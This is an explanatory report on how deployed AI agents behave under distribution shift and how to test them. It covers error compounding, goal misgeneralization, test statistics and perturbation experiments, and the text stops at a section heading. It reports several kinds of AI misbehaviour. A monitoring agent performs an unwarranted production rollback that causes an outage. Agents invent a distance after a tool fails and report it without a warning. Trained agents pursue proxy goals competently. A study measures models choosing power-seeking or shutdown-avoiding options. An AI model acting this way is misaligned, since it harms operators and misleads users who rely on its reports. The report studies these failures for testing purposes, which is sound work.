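# Out-of-distribution behaviour of deployed AI agents and how to test it

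## What changes when an agent leaves its test conditions

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through other software, with little or no human supervision. Developers and buyers test agents before deploying them, but those tests cover only the conditions the testers thought of. Deployed agents also encounter other conditions, such as odd requests, renamed tools, missing data and quarterly events. Researchers who work on out-of-distribution behaviour study whether an agent still does what its owners intended under such conditions, and how to find out in advance.

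Sayali Patil, an AI infrastructure and product leader, described an example in VentureBeat (2026). An agent that monitors a company's servers for faults reads an anomaly score of 0.87 for a production cluster, a group of machines doing live work. The score is above the agent's threshold of 0.75, and the agent has permission to use the rollback service, which returns software to an earlier version. It does so, causing a four-hour outage. There was no fault, only a scheduled batch job that the agent had never encountered before. The engineers had checked normal operation, run load tests and done a security review, but nobody had checked what the agent would do with something unfamiliar.

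Patil offers this as a scenario and names no company, but some reposts present it as news. *AI Agent Outage Exposes Systemic Testing Gaps* dates the outage to "this week" and adds quotations from experts who do not appear in Patil's article. The story therefore illustrates a problem but gives no evidence of how often it occurs. The sample log in Patil's article shows that the agent had only 62% of the information it would normally expect, so it faced missing data as well as an unfamiliar event. A ten-line script with the same threshold would have made the same mistake, but the case is relevant to agents because a language model could have done better by looking up the job schedule or waking an engineer.

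### The basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a scaffold as additional software that helps a model perform certain tasks. An agent's scaffold supplies its instructions, memory and tools, and the loop in which it acts, reads the result and acts again. A tool call is one request to an outside program, such as the rollback service. The definition of an agentic system in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also includes the condition that people check the system much less often than it acts. Patil's agent meets this condition because nobody checked its work between the score and the rollback, unlike a chatbot whose user reads every answer.

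A distribution is the mix of situations a system meets, including how often each one comes up. Distribution shift is a difference between the mix in training or testing and the mix in use. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) writes it as p_train ≠ p_test, where "test" means any data the system handles after training, and sorts shifts by what changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input stays the same. In label shift, some answers become more common and others rarer. In concept shift, the same input calls for a different answer. The rollback scenario looks most like concept shift, because a score of 0.87 had previously indicated a fault but that night indicated a batch job. The score was not unusual, so a filter for unusual inputs could easily have missed it.

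A situation is out of distribution if it was absent or very rare in training or testing. The training half is hard to apply to a language model, because hardly anyone can say what was missing from the enormous amounts of text it was trained on. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoided this problem with a toy case, training a model from scratch on machine-written stories with practically no typing errors and then giving it stories that contained them. Someone who rents a commercial model can't do this. The training data for the model inside Patil's agent almost certainly included text about batch jobs, but the agent had not encountered this job on this cluster in any test or on any earlier night. For deployed agents, then, the practical comparison is mostly with the tests.

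### What can shift

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the fullest breakdown of what can change, which they call OpenAgent. They describe an agent's situation by the user's request, the available tools and the observations those tools return. Each can change separately, or all can change together. The agents trained in their study all performed somewhat worse when conditions changed.

Users phrase requests in ways that testers don't. A tester types "Find the phone number of the Station Hotel", and a customer types "what do I ring for that place by the station, we stayed there last year, lovely breakfast". Both want the same number, but the customer leaves out the hotel's name and adds a remark about breakfast that the agent doesn't need.

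*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) found this kind of drift in a million queries that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. On MAUVE, a measure of overlap between two bodies of text where a score near 0 means a large shift, English prompts from different periods averaged 0.54 and prompts from different places averaged 0.05. The researchers then fine-tuned small open models on one slice of the prompts and compared each with a copy trained on prompts from the same period, user group or place as the test questions. The matched copy won 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% where the shift was between user groups. Another language model judged the answers, and the win rates don't show how much worse the losing answers were. The models also had only 7 to 14 billion parameters and were trained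 on narrow slices of data, so they are very different from a leading agent in 2026. The study is therefore stronger evidence that requests drift than of how much the drift harms performance.

Tools change when a supplier renames, merges or redefines them. Suppose a ticket-booking agent has always used a tool called "adult price". The supplier then changes this tool to return only the service fee, adds a new tool with an unfamiliar name that returns the price, and documents both changes. An agent that relies on the tool's name will quote customers the fee instead of the price. In other cases only the name changes, and the agent should keep using the tool as before. The agent has to read the documentation to know which kind of change has happened.

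A tool's output can change even if the tool does not. For example, a weather service that has always returned a temperature might return an empty reply with no error message, or a customer database might return a notice that account 1024 has closed and that the agent should use 2048. Lv and colleagues point out that the agent must distinguish an anomaly that calls for a new plan from a failure that makes the task impossible.

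In a domain shift, many parts of an agent's task change at once. For example, an agent that looked up addresses might be moved to registering patients at a clinic. The vocabulary, tools and replies are all new, but the underlying routine (search, select, confirm) is the same.

All of these changes come from outside, but an agent can also cause a shift. After the rollback in Patil's scenario, the next readings would come from a cluster in the middle of an outage that the agent caused. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, makes the more general point that the data a language model receives in interactive use depends on the model's own behaviour. It concludes that robustness in this setting is closer to monitoring a changing system than to certifying a fixed one.

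Other agents also change the conditions an agent works in. One agent that switches off idle servers to save money and another that starts spare servers to keep a website fast may each pass their tests. If both manage the same servers, each will keep undoing the other's work, a situation that neither set of tests included.

Updates can also change the agent itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes in unusual detail how three changes to the company's coding agent made it worse in March and April 2026, although none of them altered the model.

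- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. Its own tests had shown a slight loss of quality in exchange for speed. Users disliked the trade, and the company reversed it on 7 April.
- On 26 March it shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the clearing happened again on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its course. The bug had passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and the company needed more than a week to find it.
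- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. Several weeks of internal testing had turned up no problem. After complaints, a broader set of evaluations included one that showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic's evaluations did not at first reproduce what users were reporting, even though the company has every reason to test its own product well. An old test result may no longer hold, because the scaffold can change while the model stays the same. Much safety testing questions the bare model, with no scaffold at all. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "scaffold-generalization" for the assumption that the model's answers predict what an agent built on it will do. It calls this assumption strong and unsubstantiated, since an agent differs from a bare model in its inputs, outputs, interactions and internal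 processing, but it describes its own evidence as preliminary. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites an evaluation by Yin and colleagues, on 750 tasks for agents with a physical or simulated body, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, advises evaluators to record the version of the system, its environment and the assumptions that link test behaviour to risk.

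### Why a shift does more to an agent than to a classifier

A spam filter is a classifier that gives each email one label. If it mislabels an unusual email, that email goes to the wrong folder, but the error doesn't affect how the filter labels the next one.

An agent chooses each action from the history of its task so far. Lv and colleagues write the history at step t as hₜ = (q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁), where q is the request, each a is an action and each o is the observation that followed it. An observation made at step 3 therefore remains in the history at every later step. If the agent misreads an empty reply as "no bookings found", it may then cancel the room, tell the guest and close the file, and each step will look reasonable given the one before.

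Longer tasks make this worse even when nothing unusual happens. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to calculate the longest task that an agent can complete with success rate s, which is roughly ln(s)/ln(p). An agent has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and about 693 steps at 99.9%. A shift that lowers per-step accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point might barely register in a test of single steps, but could still reduce the length of task the agent can complete by a large factor.

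The independence assumption overestimates how well some models perform. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came in. They then rewrote the earlier part of the conversation so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models showed it too, but models that reason at length before answering did not. A follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), found that accuracy held on a simpler task, a written counter that goes up by one each time, where it had failed on the running total. This suggests that the difficulty of each step matters as well as the number of steps.

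An early observation can always affect an agent's later decisions. Whether it does damage depends on the model, and reasoning models have overcome at least one version of the problem, in which wrong totals were planted in the model's own earlier answers. A misleading reading from a trusted tool is a different problem, and an agent that reasons carefully from a false reading can still decide on a rollback. Unlike a spam filter, though, an agent can look again, query another source, and correct itself before acting.

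### Three outcomes

An agent in unfamiliar conditions may fail at the task, for example by calling a tool that no longer exists, repeating the same steps, or returning nonsense. It may instead carry out the wrong action competently. Or it may recognise that it cannot handle the situation and either stop or escalate, which means asking a person to decide.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows the difference between failing and competently doing the wrong thing, using small game-playing agents with no language model. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles expertly, but it ran past the coin to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, and no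 test with the coin in its usual place could have distinguished that goal from the intended one. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this behaviour.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) applies the label more strictly, only to systems that were able to pursue the intended goal in the new conditions. Otherwise, the failure is one of capability. By that standard Patil's scenario is undecided, because the agent may have had no way to find out about the batch job. A tester could settle this by giving the agent the job schedule and sending the same score again. If the agent still rolled back, ignorance would no longer explain it. The answer also affects the remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that improvements which normally help a system to generalise may do harm when its goal is wrong, because the system then pursues that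 goal more competently. In Patil's scenario, a less capable agent might have failed to carry out the rollback and left the cluster running.

Ordinary success rates record stopping worse than any other outcome, because a benchmark that counts completed tasks will mark a sensible refusal as a failure. Lv and colleagues test whether an agent stops when the request lacks information that the task needs, or when an essential tool has failed and nothing can replace it. Neither applied to Patil's agent, which had complete instructions and a working tool. It needed to doubt what the score meant, which is a subtler thing to test for. An agent can also escalate too often. If it woke an engineer for every score above 0.75, it would do little more than a simple alarm, at greater expense.

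Patil raises three questions about such an agent, concerning testing, observability and identity governance. Testing puts an agent through chosen conditions, usually before release, to find out whether it will behave as intended. Observability means collecting and reading records of an agent's work to see what it is doing. Identity governance settles whom an agent acts for, what it may access and who answers for it. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes a corresponding principle for each among its ten for managing agents: validated deployment, auditability and traceable identity, respectively.

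## Theory: why good test results may not carry over

A test score is an average over the situations in the test, and it can mislead about how the agent will perform in later use. The mix of situations may change, or the agent's own mistakes may lead it into situations the test didn't include. The agent may have passed by pursuing a different goal that happened to coincide with the intended one. The test may also have been too short to catch a rare failure. Theorists have worked out each of these problems in models much simpler than a working agent, so whether their results apply to a real one depends on the assumptions.

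### Reweighting a test result

Let x be a situation, p(x) its share of the test and q(x) its share of actual use. Let L(x) be the expected loss in that situation, which is simply the failure rate if a failure costs 1 and a success costs 0. The expected loss in use is then

Σ q(x) L(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · L(x).

The right-hand side is the test average with each result multiplied by q(x)/p(x). A tester who knows both mixes can therefore predict the failure rate in use without running new tests.

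Suppose 90% of the alerts in an agent's test are routine and 10% are odd, and the agent fails on 1% of the routine ones and 20% of the odd ones. Its failure rate in the test is 2.9%. If odd alerts make up 40% of the alerts in use, the test results can be reweighted to match by multiplying the weight of each odd alert by four and each routine alert by two-thirds. The expected failure rate then rises to 8.6%, although the agent is the same.

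This works only if L(x) stays the same, so it covers covariate shift but not concept shift. The tester also has to know q or estimate it from live use. Large weights also make the estimate noisy. If a situation makes up one in 1,000 test cases but one in ten cases in live use, its weight is 100, and in a test of 1,000 cases a single result determines a tenth of the estimate.

Where p(x) is zero, there are no test results to reweight. The rollback agent's night with the batch job was such a case. If 2% of nights are like that one and the agent fails on 1% of the others, its overall failure rate could be anywhere between 0.98% and 2.98%. More tests on ordinary nights would estimate the 1% more precisely but would not narrow the gap of two percentage points.

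Whether p(x) is zero also depends on what the tester includes in x. If x is only the anomaly score, then 0.87 did occur in testing, and the formula gives a wrong answer because the same score now calls for a different action. If x includes the job schedule, the tester can see that the case is missing from the tests. But if x is the agent's whole history, almost every x is new. Testers therefore have to group situations and assume that the agent treats all those in a group alike, and they cannot use a statistical formula to determine which grouping is right.

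### Errors that lead to unfamiliar states

Reweighting assumes that q is fixed by the outside world, but an agent's actions partly determine which situations it meets. Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed this in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* for a learner that copies an expert's demonstrations. The learner trains on the states the expert visited, so after a mistake it may reach a state the expert never visited and have no example of what to do.

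Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate the theorem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the learner disagrees with the expert at an average rate of ε over the states the expert visits, and each of the T steps has a loss between 0 and 1, the learner's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the bound is 25, half the maximum possible loss. If mistakes never led to unfamiliar states, the bound would be Tε = 0.5.

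*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains informally where the square comes from. The chance of a first error at step t is ε(1−ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and a learner that never recovers loses all T − t + 1 remaining steps. With the same numbers, this adds up to an expected loss of about 10.9 steps. The loss reaches the full 25 only when errors come as early as possible, as with a learner that has a 50% chance of error at the first step and none later, which also has an average error rate of 1%.

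| What happens after a mistake (ε = 0.01, T = 50) | Expected extra cost, in steps |
|---|---|
| Nothing, later steps are unaffected | 0.5 |
| The learner loses three steps, then recovers | 1.5 |
| The learner is lost for good, with a 1% risk at each step until then | 10.9 |
| The learner is lost for good, with all the risk at the first step | 25 |

The second row uses a gentler bound, uTε, which Ross and colleagues also prove. The term u is the most damage one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately, and ε is the error rate on the states the learner itself visits. If the expert could repair any mistake within a few steps, u is small, but if the mistake was to delete the only copy of a database, u may be as large as the number of steps left in the task. The same error rate is therefore much more dangerous where actions are hard to undo.

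Ross and colleagues based their training method, DAgger, on this observation. The learner acts, the expert labels each state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner retrains on the enlarged dataset. After enough rounds, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows in proportion to T instead of T², provided that mistakes are recoverable. This condition is essential, because *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without additional assumptions no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert during training.

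*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a more optimistic analysis of plain imitation for learners that minimise log loss, the usual training loss for language models. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the distance between the learner's complete runs and the expert's is at most 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n. Here n is the number of demonstrated runs, Π is the set of policies the learner can choose from, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. If log(|Π|/δ) is 50 and n is 10,000, the bound is 0.01 for a task of any length. This is consistent with the T²ε theorem, because that theorem starts from a known error rate per step and the newer one starts from a number of complete demonstrations. But it suggests that T²ε is too pessimistic for a learner with plenty of demonstrations and a suitable set of policies.

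Experiments with language-model agents have found the drift that the older theorem describes. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested two coding models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the work of a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted ten programming problems 50 times. The researchers converted the history at every turn into a vector and measured how far the two models' histories lay from Claude's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly. Random subsets of Claude's runs stayed close together throughout.

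A growing distance need not do any harm, since there are many ways to fix a bug. The researchers also tried a remedy, in which the student began a task, the expert finished it, and the student was trained only on the expert's part. The 32-billion-parameter model then solved 40.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, compared with 36.0% after training on a similar number of demonstrations by the expert alone. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, mixed the student's and teacher's turns within each run. This training raised the share of SWE-bench problems that a 4-billion-parameter model solved from 11.2% to 27.3%, compared with 22.9% after training only on the teacher's runs. They also measured how much the student's choices differed from the teacher's in states the student had reached. With training only on the teacher's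 runs, this divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126 as training went on, while with mixed turns it stayed near 0.10.

The damage from a mistake depends largely on whether the agent recovers. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made at least one error in 79% of its runs on one set of tool-using tasks and 96% on another, as judged by a larger model. It later corrected only 19% of the faulty steps. Such a model is closer to the lower rows of the table than to the top one, though an error in these tasks does not always ruin the result. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs on three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled a model repeating its own earlier mistakes. They warn that deciding which steps count as correct in such tasks is a matter of judgement.

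*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent a useful null model but not a confirmed law. In the studies it covers, runs tend either to go well or to derail completely, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which. An average error rate would then be a poor guide to how any single run will go.

These experiments mostly concern small models that copy larger ones. An agent trained by reinforcement learning learns from rewards for its own attempts, so it trains on the states its mistakes produce, and T²ε doesn't directly apply to it. But its training covers only the environments its developers built, and in a new environment its mistakes may again lead to states it has never seen.

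### Competence in pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for failures like that of the CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire skills that work in new places, and there must be a proxy, an easier goal that correlates with the intended one in training but not elsewhere. They point out that almost every realistic task meets both conditions. Whether an agent learns the proxy depends on what its architecture and training method make easy to learn.

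The proxy need not match the goal perfectly. In another of their games, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped the agent earn more reward. The agent learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself, and in test levels with twice as many keys as chests, it still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

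*Goal Misgeneralization* applies its title term only to systems capable of the intended task. It counts a system as capable if a better prompt or a little extra training would get it to do the task in the new setting. The system's behaviour must also fit some other goal that was consistent with its training, but the definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything. In one example, the researchers showed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression such as j + o − 6. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. Asking at least one question had worked in all ten dialogues.

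A test's chance of exposing a wrong goal depends on how many of its cases lead to different behaviour under that goal than under the right one. If 2% of test levels have a displaced coin, a tester who draws 100 levels at random has a 13% chance of drawing none with a displaced coin (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). With 500 levels, the chance is negligible. But if no level has a displaced coin, drawing more levels won't help. This is the missing-support problem again, except that the agent's high scores also give testers a reason to trust it.

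Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state this point as a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose the best actions for two goals are the same in all the training conditions but very different elsewhere. If the training method may produce any agent that performs optimally in training, then it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere, even if all the feedback was correct. The lemma shows only that this can happen. Real training methods favour some agents over others that score equally well, and the lemma gives no probability that they will favour the wrong one.

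Some of these preferences follow patterns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, most of them on one object and then on another. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. Giving each object a single score was enough to predict which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for checking. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, shape usually mattered more than colour, and reversing the order of training could change the final preferences. Language models also train in stages, so an early stage might have similar lasting effects on them, but this experiment can't show that it does because its agents were small image-processing networks.

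For language-model agents, the case rests more on argument than on experiments of this kind. Syed and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on human or automated feedback may reward answers that look correct over work that is correct. Over a long task, even a small difference between the two can influence many actions before anyone notices. One possible safeguard is a process reward model, which grades each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. They note that the evidence for such models comes mainly from mathematics, where a grader can check each step separately, and that it doesn't show they would catch an agent that pursues the wrong objective through sound steps.

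The known remedies expose the agent to cases missing from its training. In CoinRun, a few randomly placed coins in training helped a great deal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that automatically choosing training situations also helps, favouring those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, since pursuing a proxy works badly in such situations. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without being told its rewards there. That method needs access to the new conditions, which a developer doesn't have before an unforeseen shift.

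### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model records what causes what, so it can be used to predict the effect of a change as well as what usually occurs together. The closer the agent's performance is to optimal, the more accurate its model must be.

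The proof shows how to infer the model from the agent's choices. In a simplified case, an agent must say whether a server is faulty, with no other information, and scores a point for being right. An experimenter tells the agent that they will force a fault with probability m and otherwise leave the server alone. If the natural fault rate is f, the total chance of a fault is m + (1−m)f, and the best answer switches from "healthy" to "faulty" when this passes one half. An agent that switches at m = 0.375 must be acting as if f = 0.2. With enough such experiments on every variable, the experimenter can recover the whole causal structure, including variables the agent never observes directly.

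The assumptions are strong. The agent has to handle interventions on all the relevant variables, and the experimenter has to know what the agent is trying to achieve. The original theorem also covers only tasks where the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment, such as diagnosis, which excludes most of what tool-using agents do. Richens and Everitt expected it to extend to other tasks, and Friedl and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Ceriscioli and Mohan that extends it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) adds an exception for agents that look only one step ahead, which can be optimal without learning how their actions change the world.

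The theorem is most useful to testers for predicting failure. If an agent hasn't learned that batch jobs raise anomaly scores, some change in how often those jobs run will make the agent unreliable. But passing a finite set of tests doesn't show that an agent has the full model, because the theorem requires good performance under far more shifts than anyone could try.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether the agent's goal is the intended one. Friedl and colleagues, who include Richens and Everitt, stress that it takes the goal as given. An agent could understand perfectly how its environment works and still use that knowledge to run to the right-hand end of the level. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any goal defined on the same environment, so the understanding that makes an agent robust would help it pursue a wrong goal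 just as well as the intended one.

### How much a clean test proves

If an agent's true failure rate is r, the chance that it completes n independent test runs without a failure is (1−r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

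Even a failure rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure. A single failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the upper bound to about 0.16%.

The bound holds only if the runs are independent, and in agent tests they often are not. If the 3,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios repeated 30 times each, they measure the agent's behaviour in those scenarios well but include only 100 draws from the range of scenarios it might meet. If the agent nearly always behaves the same way when a scenario is repeated, the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.1%. The runs must also use the version of the agent that is deployed. Finally, the bound applies only to the mix of situations in the test, so 3,000 failure-free runs without a batch job put no limit on the failure rate with one.

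Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same number of test prompts by estimating the probability that a model will misbehave on each one, rather than recording only whether it did. A prompt that produces a safe answer in a test may still have a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful one. If 10,000 prompts each carried that risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 63%.

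They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. Under fairly general statistical conditions, −log(−log P) rises in a straight line with log n, where P is the probability for the riskiest prompt in n. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 0.1% and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1%. This tenfold increase in prompts has shrunk −log P by a third. Continuing the line predicts about 4.6% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

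In their experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, and the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the risk in about a third of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the values instead of using only the highest, underestimated it in 72% of cases. They also tested whether a model given one of 100,000 system prompts would choose options that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The average error in the predicted worst-case probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

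These were multiple-choice questions, and the researchers caution that such answers may not reflect what a model does when it acts freely. For an agent, each estimate would require repeating a long task many times, which would cost far more than sampling a short answer. The forecasts also depend on only ten data points, and the experiments checked them only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test.

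The largest assumption is that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues vary only the number of prompts and leave shifts in the kind of prompt for later work. They suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release, which helps as long as future prompts resemble those. Their method can therefore predict that a one-in-a-million prompt will cause trouble in a large deployment, but only if the population the tester samples from includes such prompts.

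The calculations in this section need numbers that theory can't supply. A company has to count how often its own cluster runs an unexpected batch job. Experiments are also needed to find out whether a current agent that sees a strange reading will check the job schedule, call an engineer or start a rollback.

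## Experiments that change instructions, tools and surroundings

The most direct way to test how a change affects an agent is to give it the same task twice, once as usual and once with the change. Researchers call the change a perturbation. The model, scaffold, settings and grader stay the same in both runs. If an agent can book a hotel with a tool named "search hotels" but fails when the same tool is named "find lodging", the new name probably caused the failure.

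When an agent's result changes after a task is altered, the alteration is only probably the cause, because agents also vary from run to run when nothing has changed. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks in their original form and 70 in an altered form. The alteration may have broken ten tasks and fixed none, or 25 tasks may have gone from pass to fail and 15 from fail to pass. In the second case, much of the movement could be chance. Repeated runs show how often results change without any alteration. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), which tests agents on scientific work, therefore runs every version of a task three times.

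The altered task must also have a right answer. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) deleted one number from the agent's notes for a task about a company acquisition. The correct answer stayed the same, but the agent now had to ask a simulated user for the number before it could do the calculation. A separate model checked that each altered task contained only one change, kept its original goal and could still be completed. Without such a check, an agent might fail only because the researchers had made the task impossible.

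### A small agent in a changed sandbox

Lv and colleagues used paired tests to compare two ways of training an agent. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and built a closed world of places in Beijing with scrambled names and phone numbers, so that the model couldn't answer from memory. Twelve tools looked up facts such as a place's coordinates or calculated its ticket price. They trained one copy of the model to imitate worked examples and another by reinforcement learning, with 80% of the reward for a correct answer and 20% for the correct format.

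The training set had 6,050 samples and the test set 880. The researchers sorted their changes into four tiers: perception (the wording of requests and tools), interaction (the tools' replies), reasoning (the rules and order by which the tools work), and internalization (impossible tasks and moves to a new subject). The table shows the share of correct answers at the end of training. Where the researchers changed one tool at a time, it gives the result for the tool that returns adult ticket prices.

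| What changed in the test | Trained by imitation | Trained by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| The request came inside irrelevant chat | 75.2% | 61.0% |
| The tool had a new name with the same meaning | 78.5% | 87.7% |
| The tool had a random code for a name | 66.8% | 79.2% |
| The documentation forbade the tool's old use | 40.8% | 64.3% |
| The tool's reply said to use a different tool | 48.9% | 88.5% |
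| The discount in the price calculation changed | 68.9% | 92.3% |
| The tools worked in reverse order | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| The whole task moved to a medical setting | 59.2% | 87.8% |

Giving a familiar name a new meaning hurt the agents' performance more than using a meaningless name. In the forbidden-tool test, both agents sometimes still called the price tool after it began to return only a service fee, as in the earlier ticket-booking example. In one transcript from a similar test, according to the documentation, the coordinates tool now returned only a fixed location for the Eiffel Tower. The agent called it and reported the result as the location the user had asked for.

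The agent trained by reinforcement learning was more robust in most cases. Lv and colleagues suggest that penalties for wrong calls taught it to read what the tools do, while the agent trained by imitation learned to associate tool names with situations. That explanation doesn't account for the second row of the table, where the request arrived inside a long, friendly message about old notes and pleasant days. There, the agent trained by reinforcement learning lost 30 percentage points, compared with seven for the agent trained by imitation.

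Neither method coped with a reversed tool order. In training, a name led to coordinates, coordinates to a phone number, and a phone number back to a name. The researchers then reversed this loop, so that a name led to a phone number, and documented the change. Both agents often kept acting as if the old order applied. The exact scores warrant some caution because the imitator's score on this test rose from 15% at 600 training steps to 40% at 800.

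Some tasks had no solution. In one, the distance tool stopped working and nothing could replace it. The agent trained by imitation received the error message and replied that it had calculated the distance as 10,343.2 metres. The agent trained by reinforcement noted that the tool was unavailable, proposed to "assume the distance is approximately 10000 meters", and gave that as its answer. On other occasions it correctly said that it couldn't calculate the distance. Lv and colleagues trace both failures to training. The first agent's training examples contained only successful calls, and the second agent was never rewarded for stopping. A person who read the second agent's reasoning would see that it had invented the number, but neither agent included a warning with its invented answer.

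The researchers also replaced the simulated distance tool with a commercial mapping service and retrained both agents. The same patterns appeared, so the sandbox's simulated replies probably did not cause them. This check covered only one tool and one small model.

### Training on disturbances

Lv and colleagues then added disturbed examples, which made up 30% of the imitator's training data. Some contained a reply that redirected the agent, followed by the right correction. Others contained a fatal error followed by a refusal, or tools with reworded names and descriptions. At 800 training steps, the agent refused to answer at 99.6% of fatal errors, compared with 0.2% without these examples. With the forbidden price tool, its accuracy was only 4.1% below normal, compared with 50.4% before, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything.

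The researchers trained further copies on one kind of disturbance each to see whether such training also helps with changes it did not include. Examples of fatal errors alone raised refusals to 99.2%, but accuracy in the test with the forbidden tool remained 38.9% below normal. Examples of redirection alone, which teach the agent to try another tool, nearly removed the loss in the redirection test, but that agent refused only 1.7% of the impossible tasks.

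More encouragingly, training on reworded tools alone reduced the loss under reversed tool order from 28.0% to 10.6%, even though the training examples included no reversed orders. The size of this gain is uncertain because the original loss is about 52% in the paper's detailed results. Still, the result suggests that an agent forced to read descriptions can handle some changes that weren't in its training.

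The gain in refusals is weaker evidence of that kind because the training examples and the test both contained fatal errors with no alternative tool. Lv and colleagues didn't test the remedy on their other kind of impossible task, in which the user leaves out necessary information. The 99.6% therefore shows that a model can learn to stop when it receives a message that a tool is no longer available. Patil's rollback agent received a plausible score instead of such a message.

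Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, applied a similar remedy to reinforcement learning. They added unclear users and faulty tool replies to up to half of an agent's practice runs, and made these disturbances harder whenever the agent's success rate in disturbed runs came within five percentage points of its rate in clean ones. On airline tasks with added noise, a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 46.0%, compared with 39.0% after the same kind of training without noise. It also improved on ordinary benchmarks. But the training noise fell into much the same categories as the test noise, and several researchers worked on both. The experiment shows that agents can learn to handle new cases of the kinds of problem they trained on, which is useful for problems a developer can list in advance.

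### Commercial models and the robustness ratio

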